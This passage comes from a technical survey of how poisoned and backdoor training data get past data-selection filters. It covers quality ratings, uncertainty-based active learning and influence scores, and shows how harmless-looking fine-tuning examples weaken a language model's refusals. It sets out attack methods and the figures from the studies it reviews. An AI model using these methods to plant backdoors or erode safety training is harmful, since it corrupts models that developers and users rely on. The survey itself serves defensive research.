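The early-learning explanation only applies if the scoring model has trained on the poison. The scoring models in the image experiments had, but many selectors for instruction data use models that have trained on little or none of it. The GPT-2 model in Superfiltering trains on none of the poison, and the selection model in LESS trains on only about 5% of it. If a model hasn't learned the backdoor, there is no reason to expect triggered examples to be easy for it.

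In an early attack on instruction tuning, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*) wanted models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. Their dirty-label poison consisted of strongly negative texts about him labelled as positive. They picked the texts that a similar model was most certain were negative, because these should change the weights most. This choice also gives the poison a high loss. The attack worked almost every time on thirteen tasks that were not in the training data, with models of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

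Wan and colleagues then tried removing the examples with the highest loss. They had to remove 6.3% of the training set to get rid of half the poison. A selector that prefers high-loss examples would keep this poison. After longer training, however, the models had learned the poison and its loss was low, so the same selector could keep the poison at one checkpoint and discard it at a later one.

Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, tested more recent selectors on poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless requests. Before they adapted the poison to any selector, the difficulty score IFD slightly concentrated it (enrichment 1.21), while DEITA, which rates complexity and response quality, removed most of it (enrichment 0.27). They reported results without adaptation for only one kind of poison, so the comparison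 may not hold for others.

### Quality filters and badly written poison

Researchers had evidence by 2023 that quality ratings could remove poison. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1% of the 52,002 examples in the Alpaca instruction dataset. Six versions of the attack aimed to make a model speak well or badly of Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion, and a seventh aimed to make it insert a particular line into Python code. An OpenAI model wrote the poisoned responses while following a hidden instruction, such as one to be subtly negative about Biden. The researchers left this instruction out of the training examples, so the responses no longer quite fitted the requests.

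They expected this mismatch to lower the quality of the poison. To test this, they filtered the data with the rating prompt and cut-off from AlpaGasus, a selector that has ChatGPT rate each example. The filter kept about 9,200 examples, or 18% of the dataset. The table below combines their figures for the filtered data with the scores GPT-4 gave to the same OpenAI model's steered answers to a separate set of questions. The numbers of poisoned examples are calculated from the reported dataset sizes and poison shares.

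| Attack | Mark for steered answers (out of 10) | Poison kept (of 520) | Poison retention rate | Poison share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about Biden | 7.2 | 106 | 20% | 1.14% |
| Positive about abortion | 6.9 | 83 | 16% | 0.90% |
| Negative about abortion | 6.7 | 64 | 12% | 0.70% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 6.0 | 12 | 2% | 0.13% |
| Negative about Biden | 5.7 | 14 | 3% | 0.15% |
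| Negative about OpenAI | 4.7 | 3 | 1% | 0.03% |
| Inserted code | – | 6 | 1% | 0.07% |

Retention follows the marks almost exactly. The filter caught poison when the attacker's aim made the answers noticeably worse, and kept much more of it when the steered answers were still good. In the four attacks with retention of 3% or less, the trained model behaved about as it would have without poison. In the other three, filtering weakened the attack but did not fully remove its effect. For positive steering on Biden, the filter removed four-fifths of the poison but a slightly larger fraction of the clean examples, so the poison's share of the data rose.

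In 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues tested several newer quality selectors on two collections of openly harmful instruction data. The selectors generally kept fewer harmful examples as the filtering rate rose, but the amount removed varied between selectors and datasets, and some harmful examples survived even aggressive filtering. Superfiltering was the exception, because it raised the harmful share of one dataset. Its IFD score is not directly related to whether a response is harmful.

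DataMan gave mostly low ratings to openly harmful examples. Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals often received the same higher ratings as ordinary data, so a cut-off strict enough to remove them would also remove a lot of good data.

Two existing methods supplied the harmless-looking examples, and neither takes quality ratings into account. Bi-Anchor looks for ordinary examples that resemble harmful data, and differ from safe data, in a model's internal features. Self-Inf-N looks for ordinary examples with high self-influence, adjusted for length. Li, Chen and colleagues mixed 100 examples of each type with 1,900 clean ones and filtered the mixtures with DataMan. These are the poison retention rates in their Llama experiments:

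| Filtering rate | Openly harmful | Bi-Anchor | Self-Inf-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 95% | 98% |
| 30% | 6% | 88% | 83% |
| 50% | 6% | 88% | 83% |
| 70% | 6% | 88% | 83% |
| 90% | 0% | 32% | 39% |

The filter concentrated two sets of harmless-looking poison, Bi-Anchor and Self-Inf-N, although neither was designed to pass it. At a filtering rate of 70%, their enrichment was 2.9 and 2.8 respectively, compared with 0.2 for the openly harmful examples. At 90%, it rose to 3.2 and 3.9.

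The exact size of this effect is uncertain. Retention doesn't change between filtering rates of 30% and 70%, which is odd for a gradual ranking. DataMan gives whole-number ratings, so many examples tie, and how the researchers ordered the ties may have affected the result. Retention for Self-Inf-N was also lower in their experiments with Qwen 2, at 58% for the middle filtering rates and 12% for the strictest.

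Poison of this kind gets past the filter easily but is weak to begin with, and the surviving examples did limited damage. After 70% filtering, Llama 2's answers to dangerous requests had an average harmfulness rating of 2.07 with Bi-Anchor and 1.86 with Self-Inf-N, both below the 2.18 for clean data. For Llama 3, the ratings were 2.84 and 2.53, compared with 2.22 for clean data.

### What a test with old poison can establish

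Ren and colleagues give a formula that shows what these tests measure. Let r be the poison's share of the original data, Sₚ the share of poisoned examples that score above the cut-off, and S꜀ the same share for clean examples. Then

E = Sₚ / (r Sₚ + (1 − r) S꜀)

where E is the enrichment. When poison is rare, this is close to Sₚ / S꜀. For positive steering on Biden, 20.3% of the poison and 17.8% of the clean data passed the filter, which gives 1.14.

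A test with existing poison measures Sₚ for that poison only. An attacker can change Sₚ by writing different poison, without touching the selector or the clean data. Ren and colleagues did this with the refusal poison described above by generating several candidates for each instruction and submitting the one that the selector scored highest. Enrichment rose from 1.21 to 6.07 under IFD. It rose from 0.27 to 0.93 under DEITA, so the adapted poison still passed that filter less often than clean data. More than 90% of the poison from Bi-QSTO, an optimised attack by Li, Chen and colleagues, survived DataMan at a filtering rate of 90%, while none of the openly harmful examples did.

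The image results should also hold against adaptive attackers if Li, Koren and colleagues are right that fast learning is a fundamental requirement of backdoors. In their view, a trigger that is hard to learn will either fail or need much more poison. An attacker who makes poison look hard would then have to give up some of its strength. This argument is a better reason for confidence than a list of defeated attacks, because it predicts the trade-off a new attack would face.

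But the argument covers only selectors whose scoring model trains on the poison, which excludes most quality ratings and Superfiltering. Even where it applies, poisoned examples only have to score above the cut-off, not be the hardest in the dataset. Two of the nine attacks that Li, Koren and colleagues tested slowed the fall in loss to some extent, and WaNet got past EL2N, although these attacks were not designed to defeat a selector.

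Tests with old poison are therefore more informative when the filter fails. If old poison gets through, an attacker who knows the filter can reuse it. If the filter succeeds, the developer has protection against attackers who copy published methods, which is useful when the filter is already part of the pipeline. An attacker who can score examples before submitting them can achieve at least the measured retention rate, because they can use the old poison or anything that scores better.

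## Can poison be made to look uncertain, so that a filter picks it first?

An attacker can make poison look uncertain so that a filter picks it first, provided they can calculate scores with the same model that does the selecting. The clearest evidence comes from active learning, where developers choose data by its uncertainty and an attacker can add examples to the pool without labeling them.

### Selection by uncertainty in active learning

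Labels are often the most expensive part of a dataset. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning* (Mendez, 2025) gives the example of street photographs, which can take a person more than 90 minutes each to label pixel by pixel. Active learning reduces the cost by having people label only the examples that should improve the model most. A developer starts with a model trained on a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples. The model scores its uncertainty about each example in the pool, usually by entropy, margin or least confidence, and annotators label the most uncertain batch. The developer then retrains the model and repeats the process on the rest of the pool until the labelling budget runs out.

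An attacker who can only add to the pool does not control the labels. If the annotators label correctly, any poison has to be clean-label. It also has to be selected for labeling, because the developer labels only a small part of the pool and discards the rest.

Ordinary backdoor poison is unreliable under these conditions. Mendez compared poison placed in the pool before selection with poison added to images after selection. Poison added after selection succeeded more often and more consistently. On handwritten digits with the WaNet trigger, its success rate was almost 100%, while the rate for poison placed in the pool varied between about 60% and 100% from round to round. Real attackers rarely control images after selection, so they need a way to make the selector choose their poison.

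### Fabricated examples on the decision boundary

Early attacks targeted simple classifiers. A linear classifier separates two classes with a straight boundary, w·x + b = 0, and is least certain about examples that lie on it. An attacker who knows w and b can move any example x onto the boundary:

x′ = x − (w·x + b) w / ‖w‖²

If the boundary is the vertical axis, for instance, the point (3, 1) moves to (0, 1). No genuine example can be more uncertain than x′, so a selector that always takes the most uncertain example will pick it.

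In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) let an attacker add one such example to the pool before every selection. The attacker chose the point on the boundary that should help the classifier least. Pure uncertainty selection picked the fabricated example every time, and the researchers then labeled it correctly. On two-dimensional data, the attack raised the error rate for about the first 15 labels, after which the classifier recovered. Once the boundary was nearly right, more points on it may have helped refine it.

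The attack did more harm on images of handwritten fives and sixes, which have 784 pixels each. It delayed learning much longer and turned uncertainty selection from the best strategy into the worst. Picking some of the examples by another rule largely restored performance and did little harm when there was no attack. Some of the fabricated digits looked like a five and a six printed on top of each other, so a human annotator might have refused to label them.

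These experiments showed that an attacker could control what an uncertainty-based selector chose. The attacker aimed only to slow learning, so the experiments did not show whether an attacker could use that control to teach the model a particular behaviour.

### ALA: a backdoor built for the selector

In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a backdoor. Their attack, ALA, targets a working image classifier that its developer is adapting to new and unfamiliar images. The attacker can read the current model's weights and alter a small share of the new images before they enter the pool, but cannot see the original training data or influence the annotators.

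The attacker starts with images of the target class for which the model's predictions are already uncertain, and adds a faint trigger to each one. Because the trigger can lower that uncertainty, the attacker then searches slightly altered versions of each image for the one whose prediction has the highest entropy. The image still shows the same object, so a careful annotator gives it the correct label.

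Zhi and colleagues tested ALA on CIFAR-10, small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They created an unfamiliar pool by corrupting each test image until the model misclassified it. The selector took 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds. Poison made up 0.5% or 1% of the pool, and the results are averages over all ten possible target classes.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for 0.5% poison with a trigger called SIG, a faint wave pattern laid over the whole image. "Tuned" poison has gone through the search for higher entropy.

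| Selection rule | Poison selected in round 1, untuned | Poison selected in round 1, tuned | Final attack success, untuned | Final attack success, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 4.6% | 32.4% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 23.8% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 23.8% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

Under least confidence, tuning quadrupled the share of poison selected in the first round, and the final attack success was almost three times as high as under random selection. For comparison, forcing all the poison into the first batch gave a success rate of 46.0%. Selection therefore no longer limited the attack under least confidence. Accuracy on clean images from the pool was 56.6%, compared with 55.0% when the pool contained no poison, so the usual performance checks would not have revealed the attack.

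Margin selection was much less vulnerable, probably because the attacker tuned the poison for entropy, even though the three scores rank ordinary CIFAR images almost identically. Suppose the model gives a poisoned image a probability of 0.28 for one class and 0.08 for each of the other nine. Its entropy is 2.17, close to the maximum of 2.30, but its margin is 0.20. An ordinary image that the model splits evenly between two classes has an entropy of only 0.69 but a margin of zero, so margin selection would pick it before the poisoned one.

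### How concentrated the poison became

Zhi and colleagues' figures make it possible to calculate the enrichment, which they do not report. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a pool of that size would contain 50 poisoned images, and the first batch would have 100 images in total. Least confidence selected 95.8% of the poison, or about 48 images:

Poison share of the first batch = (0.5% × 95.8%) / 1% = 47.9%

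Enrichment = 95.8% / 1% = 95.8

The highest possible enrichment in this set-up is 100. Without tuning, poison would have filled about 12% of the batch, for an enrichment of 23.8. With 1% poison, least confidence selected 81.9% of the tuned images in the first round, so poison filled about 82% of the batch.

The later rounds added almost no poison. By the end, the selector had taken 10% of the pool, including the same 95.8% of the poison, so enrichment had fallen to 9.6 and poison made up 4.8% of the newly labelled images.

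Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first round of retraining moved the model's decision boundaries, so the model became less uncertain about the remaining poison, which the attacker had tuned for the old model. The margin results are consistent with this. About two-thirds of the tuned poison was still in the pool after the first round, and the next nine rounds selected only another 3.1% of the original poison, compared with about 6% for random selection. Poison that starts out uncertain can evidently become easier than average once the model has trained on some of it, as the early-learning explanation predicts. For this reason, a score summed over many epochs, like the cumulative entropy that Zhao and Wressnegger use as a defence, may be harder to manipulate.

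A developer who selects data only once gets no benefit from the later rounds. But the high concentration of poison could expose the attack. All the poison comes from a single class, so at least half of the first batch would show the same kind of object, compared with about a tenth in a balanced sample. At 1% poison, the proportion would be more than four-fifths. An annotator might well notice this, but the experiment didn't test it because Zhi and colleagues used the datasets' own labels instead of human annotators.

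### Selected poison that has little effect

The results vary widely across datasets and triggers. The next table shows the figures for tuned poison at 1% of the pool. CL, the second trigger, is a small, inconspicuous patch.

| Dataset and trigger | Poison selected in round 1 (least confidence) | Final attack success, least confidence | Final attack success, random selection | Final attack success, all poison forced in |
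|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SIG | 81.9% | 52.2% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, SIG | 76.0% | 34.8% | 21.6% | 31.5% |
| SVHN, SIG | 88.4% | 94.1% | 84.4% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CL | 77.4% | 34.9% | 11.5% | 66.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, CL | 64.5% | 23.8% | 13.3% | 47.6% |
| SVHN, CL | 64.9% | 10.2% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The paper's headline success rate of 94% comes from SVHN with the SIG trigger. With random selection, the attack succeeded 84% of the time in the same setting, so exploiting the selector added only about ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence for the attack, although the success rate is much lower.

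With the CL trigger on SVHN, the selector picked most of the poison in the first round, but the backdoor still failed. Its success rate was 10%, the same as for a trigger that does nothing, because a tenth of the test images in this ten-class dataset already belong to the target class. Forcing all the poison into training made no difference.

CL poison on CIFAR-10 had an effect, but selection through ALA was only about half as effective as forced selection (34.9% against 66.6%), even though the selector took 77.4% of the poison. Tuning may have weakened the trigger. The researchers give the same forced-selection figure for every level of tuning, which suggests that they measured it with untuned images. If so, this is another case in which making poison rank higher makes it less potent. The loss was much smaller for SIG poison on CIFAR-10.

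### Tuning against the wrong model

ALA's biggest limitation is that it needs access to the exact model. When Zhi and colleagues tuned poison on one model and submitted it to another with a different design or different random starting weights, both selection and attack success fell to about the level of random selection. Common techniques for making attacks transfer, such as tuning against several models at once, did not help.

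They found that models with similar accuracy disagree about which images have high entropy. This is compatible with the evidence that EL2N scores carry over between network designs and that small models can select data for larger ones, because those results concern rankings of ordinary images, and a selector can work well with a roughly correct ranking. ALA's poison, however, has to reach the top 1%, and it does so through small changes that exploit the exact position of one model's decision boundaries, which are in slightly different places in another model.

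Miller and colleagues had already objected to studies that gave the attacker the classifier after every round of labelling, because an outsider would have to probe the system heavily between rounds to keep up with it. The objection also applies to ALA, although the attacker needs the weights only once, just before the first selection. Zhi and colleagues did not report a test in which both models were fine-tuned from the same public model, as is common with language models. Uncertainty might transfer better in that case.

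Two earlier attacks needed less access. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) targeted systems that train a small classifier on top of a public feature extractor, a pretrained network that turns an image or sound into a list of numbers. The attacker knew the extractor but not the classifier or the selection rule. The attacker slightly altered images from different classes so that the extractor gave them all nearly the same features. Annotators label these images correctly, so the classifier receives almost identical inputs with different labels and remains uncertain about them however long it trains.

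Entropy selection then picked 500 examples from each of three datasets. With a one-layer classifier, every example it picked was poison. With a two-layer classifier, it took between 83% and 99.8% of the poison. Random selection would have taken between 1.3% and 12.6%. On CIFAR-10, where poison was 1.3% of the pool, poison was about 77 times as common in the one-layer selection as in the pool.

Accuracy on the STL-10 image dataset fell from 86% to 35% with one layer and from 84% to 70% with two. The attack does not plant a backdoor and could not easily do so in this form, because the contradictory labels that keep the classifier uncertain about the poison also stop it from learning anything consistent from those examples. Müller and Böttinger found that training the extractor along with the classifier completely prevented the attack, but this requires more labelled data than developers have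 at the start of active learning.

In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) planted a backdoor without seeing the model's weights. Their attacker could send images to the model and see either its confidence in each class or only the predicted class. The attacker used these outputs to develop a faint trigger that also reduced the model's margin, then used a stronger version of the same trigger at test time. The headline success rate is above 90%, but the averages for an attacker who saw only the predicted class were lower on the smaller datasets, at 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN.

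Querying the actual model avoids the transfer problem, but in the main experiments the attacker sent up to about 520,000 images to develop a trigger. A provider could limit or notice that much traffic. The selection rule was also easier to satisfy than ALA's. It accepted every image with a margin below a fixed threshold, so poisoned images did not have to compete with clean ones for a limited number of places.

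Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tried their images on Amazon's SageMaker labelling service in 2020, using their own model as the target. Every poisoned image met the service's default selection threshold, which was looser than the one in their main experiments. Paid annotators, who were not warned about tampering, gave 98.1% of the poisoned images the label the attacker wanted and labelled 99.1% of the clean images correctly. The researchers did not retrain a model on these labels, so the test covers selection and annotation but not the final backdoor.

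These results suggest that a private scoring model offers some protection, while a public one, like GPT-2 in Superfiltering, offers much less because the attacker doesn't have to rely on transfer.

### Choosing which examples carry the trigger

Another group of attacks uses difficulty scores to choose which examples to poison. Most backdoor attacks add the trigger to randomly chosen examples, but a model learns the backdoor better from some examples than from others. An attacker who picks those examples can reach the same success rate with less poison.

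In *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) choose which examples to poison by how often a model forgets them during training. Their original method, FUS, trains a model on poisoned data, keeps the poisoned examples that the model forgets most, replaces the others with random new ones and repeats the process. An improved version, FUS++, first narrows the candidates with a measure that takes less compute and is based on the shape of the loss around each example. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, FUS++ raised attack success from 87.1% to 92.3%. The best examples to poison depended on the trigger, so an attacker cannot find them by looking for images that are hard in general.

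Learnable poisoning sample selection, or LPS, from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, looks for high-loss poison directly. It alternates between training a stand-in model and choosing the carriers with the highest value of

ℓ(x with trigger, target label) − ℓ(x, true label)

where ℓ is the stand-in model's loss. Suppose the model gives a clean image's true class a probability of 0.95, and gives the target class 0.10 once the image has the trigger. The score is 2.30 − 0.05 = 2.25. If the probability of the true class were only 0.50, the score would be 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61. The method therefore favours images that are easy to classify when clean but hard to learn with the attacker's label.

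Zhu and colleagues chose carriers with one network, ResNet-18, and trained a larger one, ResNet-34, on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data. These are the attack success rates when every triggered image should go to a single target class:

| Trigger and poison share | Random carriers | FUS | LPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 0.054% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| BadNets, 0.216% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Blend, 0.432% | 75.7% | 80.5% | 87.2% |
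| Blend, 0.864% | 89.5% | 92.1% | 97.5% |

Choosing carriers carefully did not make the attack work when there was almost no poison, but it helped at higher poison shares. The benefit also carried over to the larger network, unlike the uncertainty of ALA's images. This attack needs carriers that are better on average, while ALA needs particular images to outrank nearly everything else in the pool.

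A third method, from *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023), chooses the images that the trigger changes least, without using a stand-in model trained on poison. The paper compares this with active learning, because these images leave a model uncertain between their true class and the attacker's target. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection* reports that the method matches or beats FUS.

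Mendez's results appear to show the opposite. Among images the selector had already chosen, those the model classified most confidently made better carriers than the most uncertain ones. But Mendez measured confidence on the clean image, and LPS also favours images that are easy when clean. If the attacker changes the label, the images the model recognises most confidently contradict their new labels most strongly. Uncertainty-based selection would tend to miss these images unless the trigger made the model uncertain. The best carriers for a backdoor may therefore differ from the images a selector is most likely to keep.

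FUS and LPS both assume that the victim trains on the whole poisoned dataset, so their success rates don't directly measure how much poison a filter would keep. Their poison might survive a selector that uses forgetting counts or loss. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 5% poison, Li, Xia and colleagues found that models forgot only about 38% of poisoned images at least once. In Toneva and colleagues' experiments, models forgot almost 69% of clean images at least once over five runs. The figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different networks, but they suggest that randomly chosen poison is easier to learn than clean data, so a forgetting-based selector would discard much of it. FUS favours the minority of poisoned images that models do forget, which such a selector would be most likely to keep.

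## Can poison be given a high influence score?

An attacker can give poison a high influence score. This is easier when the score depends on the gradient's size than when it depends on its direction, because having to match a trusted direction limits how far the poison can push the model towards the attacker's aim.

### Inflating scores for payment

Some of the clearest attacks on influence scores come from research on paying for data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) considered a developer who pays data providers according to their examples' influence on the trained model. For each validation example, the developer pays a fixed sum for the 100 most influential training examples and nothing for the rest. Most of the image experiments used 11,000 training images, so the payment rule acted like a selector keeping slightly under 1% of the data.

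The attacker supplies 100 of those images and can alter them only slightly. They cannot see the other training data, the validation set, the model's weights or the scores. But providers contribute in rounds, and most of the data carries over between rounds, so the attacker can use information from an earlier model.

Wang and colleagues designed two attacks for attackers with different knowledge. In the Shadow Attack, the attacker knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the developer trains. The attacker trains stand-in models on similar data, then alters each image to increase the dot product between its gradient and the gradients of a stand-in validation set. In the Outlier Attack, the attacker can only send images to the developer's earlier model and read its predictions. The attacker keeps each image's label but alters the image until the model is less confident of the correct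 label.

The table shows the attacker's payment as a multiple of what the unaltered data would have earned. TRAK approximates influence, and Data Shapley credits each example with its average contribution across many possible training sets.

| Data and model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, logistic regression | Influence function | 4.6 | 6.4 |
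| MNIST digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Digits dataset, small neural network | Data Shapley | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Shakespeare text, small language model | TRAK | – | 2.6 |

The Shadow Attack still doubled the payment on CIFAR-10 when the attacker's stand-in models had a different design from the developer's. It also worked when the attacker used images of the same kind in place of the real validation images.

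These gains are modest compared with those of the uncertainty attacks. In the best case, an attacker who supplied about 1% of the images won 6.7% of the paid places, an enrichment of about 7, compared with almost 96 for the best uncertainty attack. On CIFAR-10, the Outlier Attack raised the attacker's share of the payments from 0.95% to 1.76%, but random noise of similar strength raised it to 1.25%. The only test on text used a very small model.

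### Why outliers score high

Logistic regression shows most simply why the Outlier Attack works. If the model gives an image x a probability p of belonging to class 1, and the label y is 1 or 0, the gradient of the loss is

∇ℓ = (p − y) x

Suppose the label is 1 and a small change to the image lowers p from 0.95 to 0.30. The gradient becomes about 14 times as long, going from 0.05‖x‖ to about 0.70‖x‖. An influence function multiplies this gradient by terms that depend on the test image and the rest of the training data. If those terms barely change, the example's influence on each test image also becomes about 14 times as large.

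Negative scores grow in the same way as positive ones, so Wang and colleagues did not change the labels. A mislabelled image usually makes the model worse and gets a negative score. The developer would also notice a wrong label more easily.

The attacker measures these effects on the old model, but the developer calculates the scores on a new one that has trained on the altered images. Under assumptions that include a smooth loss and bounded gradients, Wang and colleagues proved that changing k of n training examples changes the scores by an amount of order k/n, so most of the gain carries over. Real networks may be less stable. According to *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025), small changes in training data can significantly reorder influence rankings. In that paper, a standard robustness analysis of deep networks could not guarantee the order of any pair of examples. The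 order may still hold without a guarantee, but an attacker can't be sure of an example's place near the cut-off.

The altered images have no common pattern for the model to learn, so each one can remain an outlier after training. Backdoor examples, by contrast, share a trigger, and once the model has learned it, their errors and gradients shrink. A developer who calculates self-influence scores late in training could therefore miss backdoor poison that would have scored high at the start.

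*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) describes attacks that raise a related score with even less knowledge. An image's memorization score is the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability when the image is left out. If these are 90% and 20%, the score is 0.7. The attacker was a data seller who could change only their own images and didn't know the exact scoring method. The most effective attack replaced each image with its pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse of the grid of pixel values. This requires no knowledge of the other data, but the new image may look nothing like the original, so the attack is most plausible where nobody inspects the images.

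Do and colleagues also proved that, for any sufficiently accurate training algorithm, some possible examples will have high memorization scores. To prevent this, a developer would have to accept lower accuracy or use a training method that limits how much any one example can change the model.

The attackers in both papers wanted money and did not try to change the model's behavior. The experiments therefore show that small changes to data can give the data a high influence score, but they do not show that the same data could carry a backdoor.

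### Ordinary examples with large gradients

Unaltered examples provide stronger evidence that large gradients can go with harm. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, for harmless examples that weaken a chat model's refusals. They reasoned that harmful data is unusual for a model trained to refuse, so unusual examples in harmless data might change the model in a similar way. To find such examples, they ranked the data by self-influence, which here is the squared length of an example's gradient.

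Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the top 100 examples made its answers much more harmful than fine-tuning on 100 random ones. More than 90% of the top examples had very short answers. Guan and colleagues explain that a model's refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of its response, and training on short answers changes mainly those tokens. The resulting model was of limited use to an attacker because it answered dangerous questions in only a word or two.

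Their improved score, Self-Inf-N, also rewards length:

Self-Inf-N = log(self-influence + 1) + log(answer length + 1)

Suppose a one-token answer has a self-influence of 1,000 and a 150-token answer has a self-influence of 20. Their scores are 6.91 + 0.69 = 7.60 and 3.04 + 5.02 = 8.06, so the longer answer ranks higher despite its much smaller gradient. The next table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for the model's answers to dangerous requests after fine-tuning on each kind of data. Bi-Anchor is an earlier method that uses gradient direction.

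| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 chosen by Self-Inf-N | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| 100 chosen by Bi-Anchor | 3.52 | 3.40 |

One hundred openly harmful examples gave 3.55, about the same as the harmless-looking ones. The examples chosen with the 7-billion-parameter model also weakened refusals in larger Llama 2 models and in models from four other families. But ALA's images lost their advantage when the attacker tuned them on the wrong model. Ordinary text may transfer better because its effect doesn't depend on tiny changes fitted to one model's decision boundaries.

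These results suggest that a developer who selects data by gradient size could weaken a model's refusals without an attacker. It is less clear how much this would happen in practice. A size-based selector uses self-influence without the length term, so it would rank the short answers higher, and those did less practical harm. One hundred examples is also about 0.2% of Alpaca, and most selectors keep far more. On Dolly, harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 selected examples and then fell with more.

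The evidence on mixtures is also divided. Guan and colleagues trained a model on a set of 2,000 examples, 1% of which were Self-Inf-N, and it was noticeably more harmful than one trained on random data, especially with small training batches. Li, Chen and colleagues found much weaker effects from Self-Inf-N examples that had passed a quality filter.

An attacker who only needs a large gradient can simply write short answers. This wouldn't help against LESS, because cosine similarity ignores gradient size.

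### Ordinary examples that point towards harm

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, built Bi-Anchor as a simplified version of LESS. In place of a useful skill, its targets are a set of harmful examples to resemble and a set of safe ones to differ from:

Score(z) = g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

Here g(z) is the gradient of a candidate example, scaled to unit length. The vector g_harm is the average gradient for ten dangerous requests with compliant answers, and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers.

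Fine-tuning on the top 100 examples from Alpaca made the Llama 2 chat model comply fully with 66.5% of dangerous requests, compared with 13.0% for random examples. With Dolly, the figures were 53.3% and 8.2%. The ten dangerous requests all concerned illegal activities, but the damage extended to other kinds of request.

The second anchor was essential. When He, Xia and Henderson ranked Dolly by similarity to the harmful examples alone, the ranking almost reversed: training on the top 100 gave a compliance rate of 4.9%, while training on the bottom 100 gave 47.9%. With both anchors, the rates were 53.3% for the top 100 and 17.5% for the bottom 100. Similarity to a single gradient direction can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour, whether the direction is one a developer trusts or one an attacker uses.

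Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems. Randomly chosen mathematics data also weakened refusals more than random examples from general instruction datasets did. A developer who used LESS to select data for mathematical skill would presumably favour such examples. The trusted direction might then overlap with the direction that weakens refusals, in which case the selector would offer little protection.

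### How much a trusted direction limits an attacker

Geometry shows how much harm a direction score can rule out. Let t be the trusted direction, a the attacker's direction and g the direction of a poisoned example's gradient, all unit vectors, so their dot products are cosines. Let c be the cosine between t and a. Suppose the selector keeps an example only if the cosine between its gradient and t is at least s.

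Each of the other two vectors can be split into a part along t and a part at right angles to it:

a = c t + √(1 − c²) n

g = x t + √(1 − x²) m

Here n and m are unit vectors at right angles to t, and x is the poisoned example's cosine with the trusted direction. Multiplying the two expressions gives

g·a = xc + √((1 − x²)(1 − c²)) (m·n)

The attacker wants this to be as large as possible. The best choice of m is n, which makes m·n equal to 1. When c is less than s, raising x above the cut-off only lowers the result, so the attacker does best by just passing, with x = s. The largest possible cosine with the attacker's direction is then

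sc + √((1 − s²)(1 − c²))

When c is at least s, the attacker's own direction already passes the filter and the maximum is 1.

| Cosine needed for selection (s) | Unrelated aims (c = 0) | Partly opposed aims (c = −0.5) | Strongly opposed aims (c = −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.39 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | −0.07 | −0.62 |

With a cut-off of 0.3, poison can have a cosine of up to 0.95 with the attacker's direction if the attacker's and developer's aims are unrelated, and up to 0.68 if they are partly opposed. If this maximum is negative, any example the selector keeps must push the model away from the attacker's aim. The filter therefore gives strong protection only if the cut-off is high or the attacker's aim directly opposes the developer's.

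Many harmful aims are probably mostly unrelated to the skill a developer is selecting for. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, and with the 8,192 numbers that LESS keeps for each example, their cosine is typically about 0.01. Real gradients are not random, so they may be more alike than this, but a backdoor does not have to hinder progress in, for example, translation.

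LESS is more complicated than this model. It adds up cosines from several checkpoints, which makes the attacker's task harder because poison has to score well at each of them or very well at some. But an example needs to match only one subtask, so the attacker can choose whichever trusted direction is closest to their own. LESS also keeps a set share of the data, so the cut-off score varies with the dataset.

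### Can real data produce such gradients?

The formula gives an upper bound because it assumes that the attacker can find an example with any gradient direction, and some directions may not be possible with real images or text.

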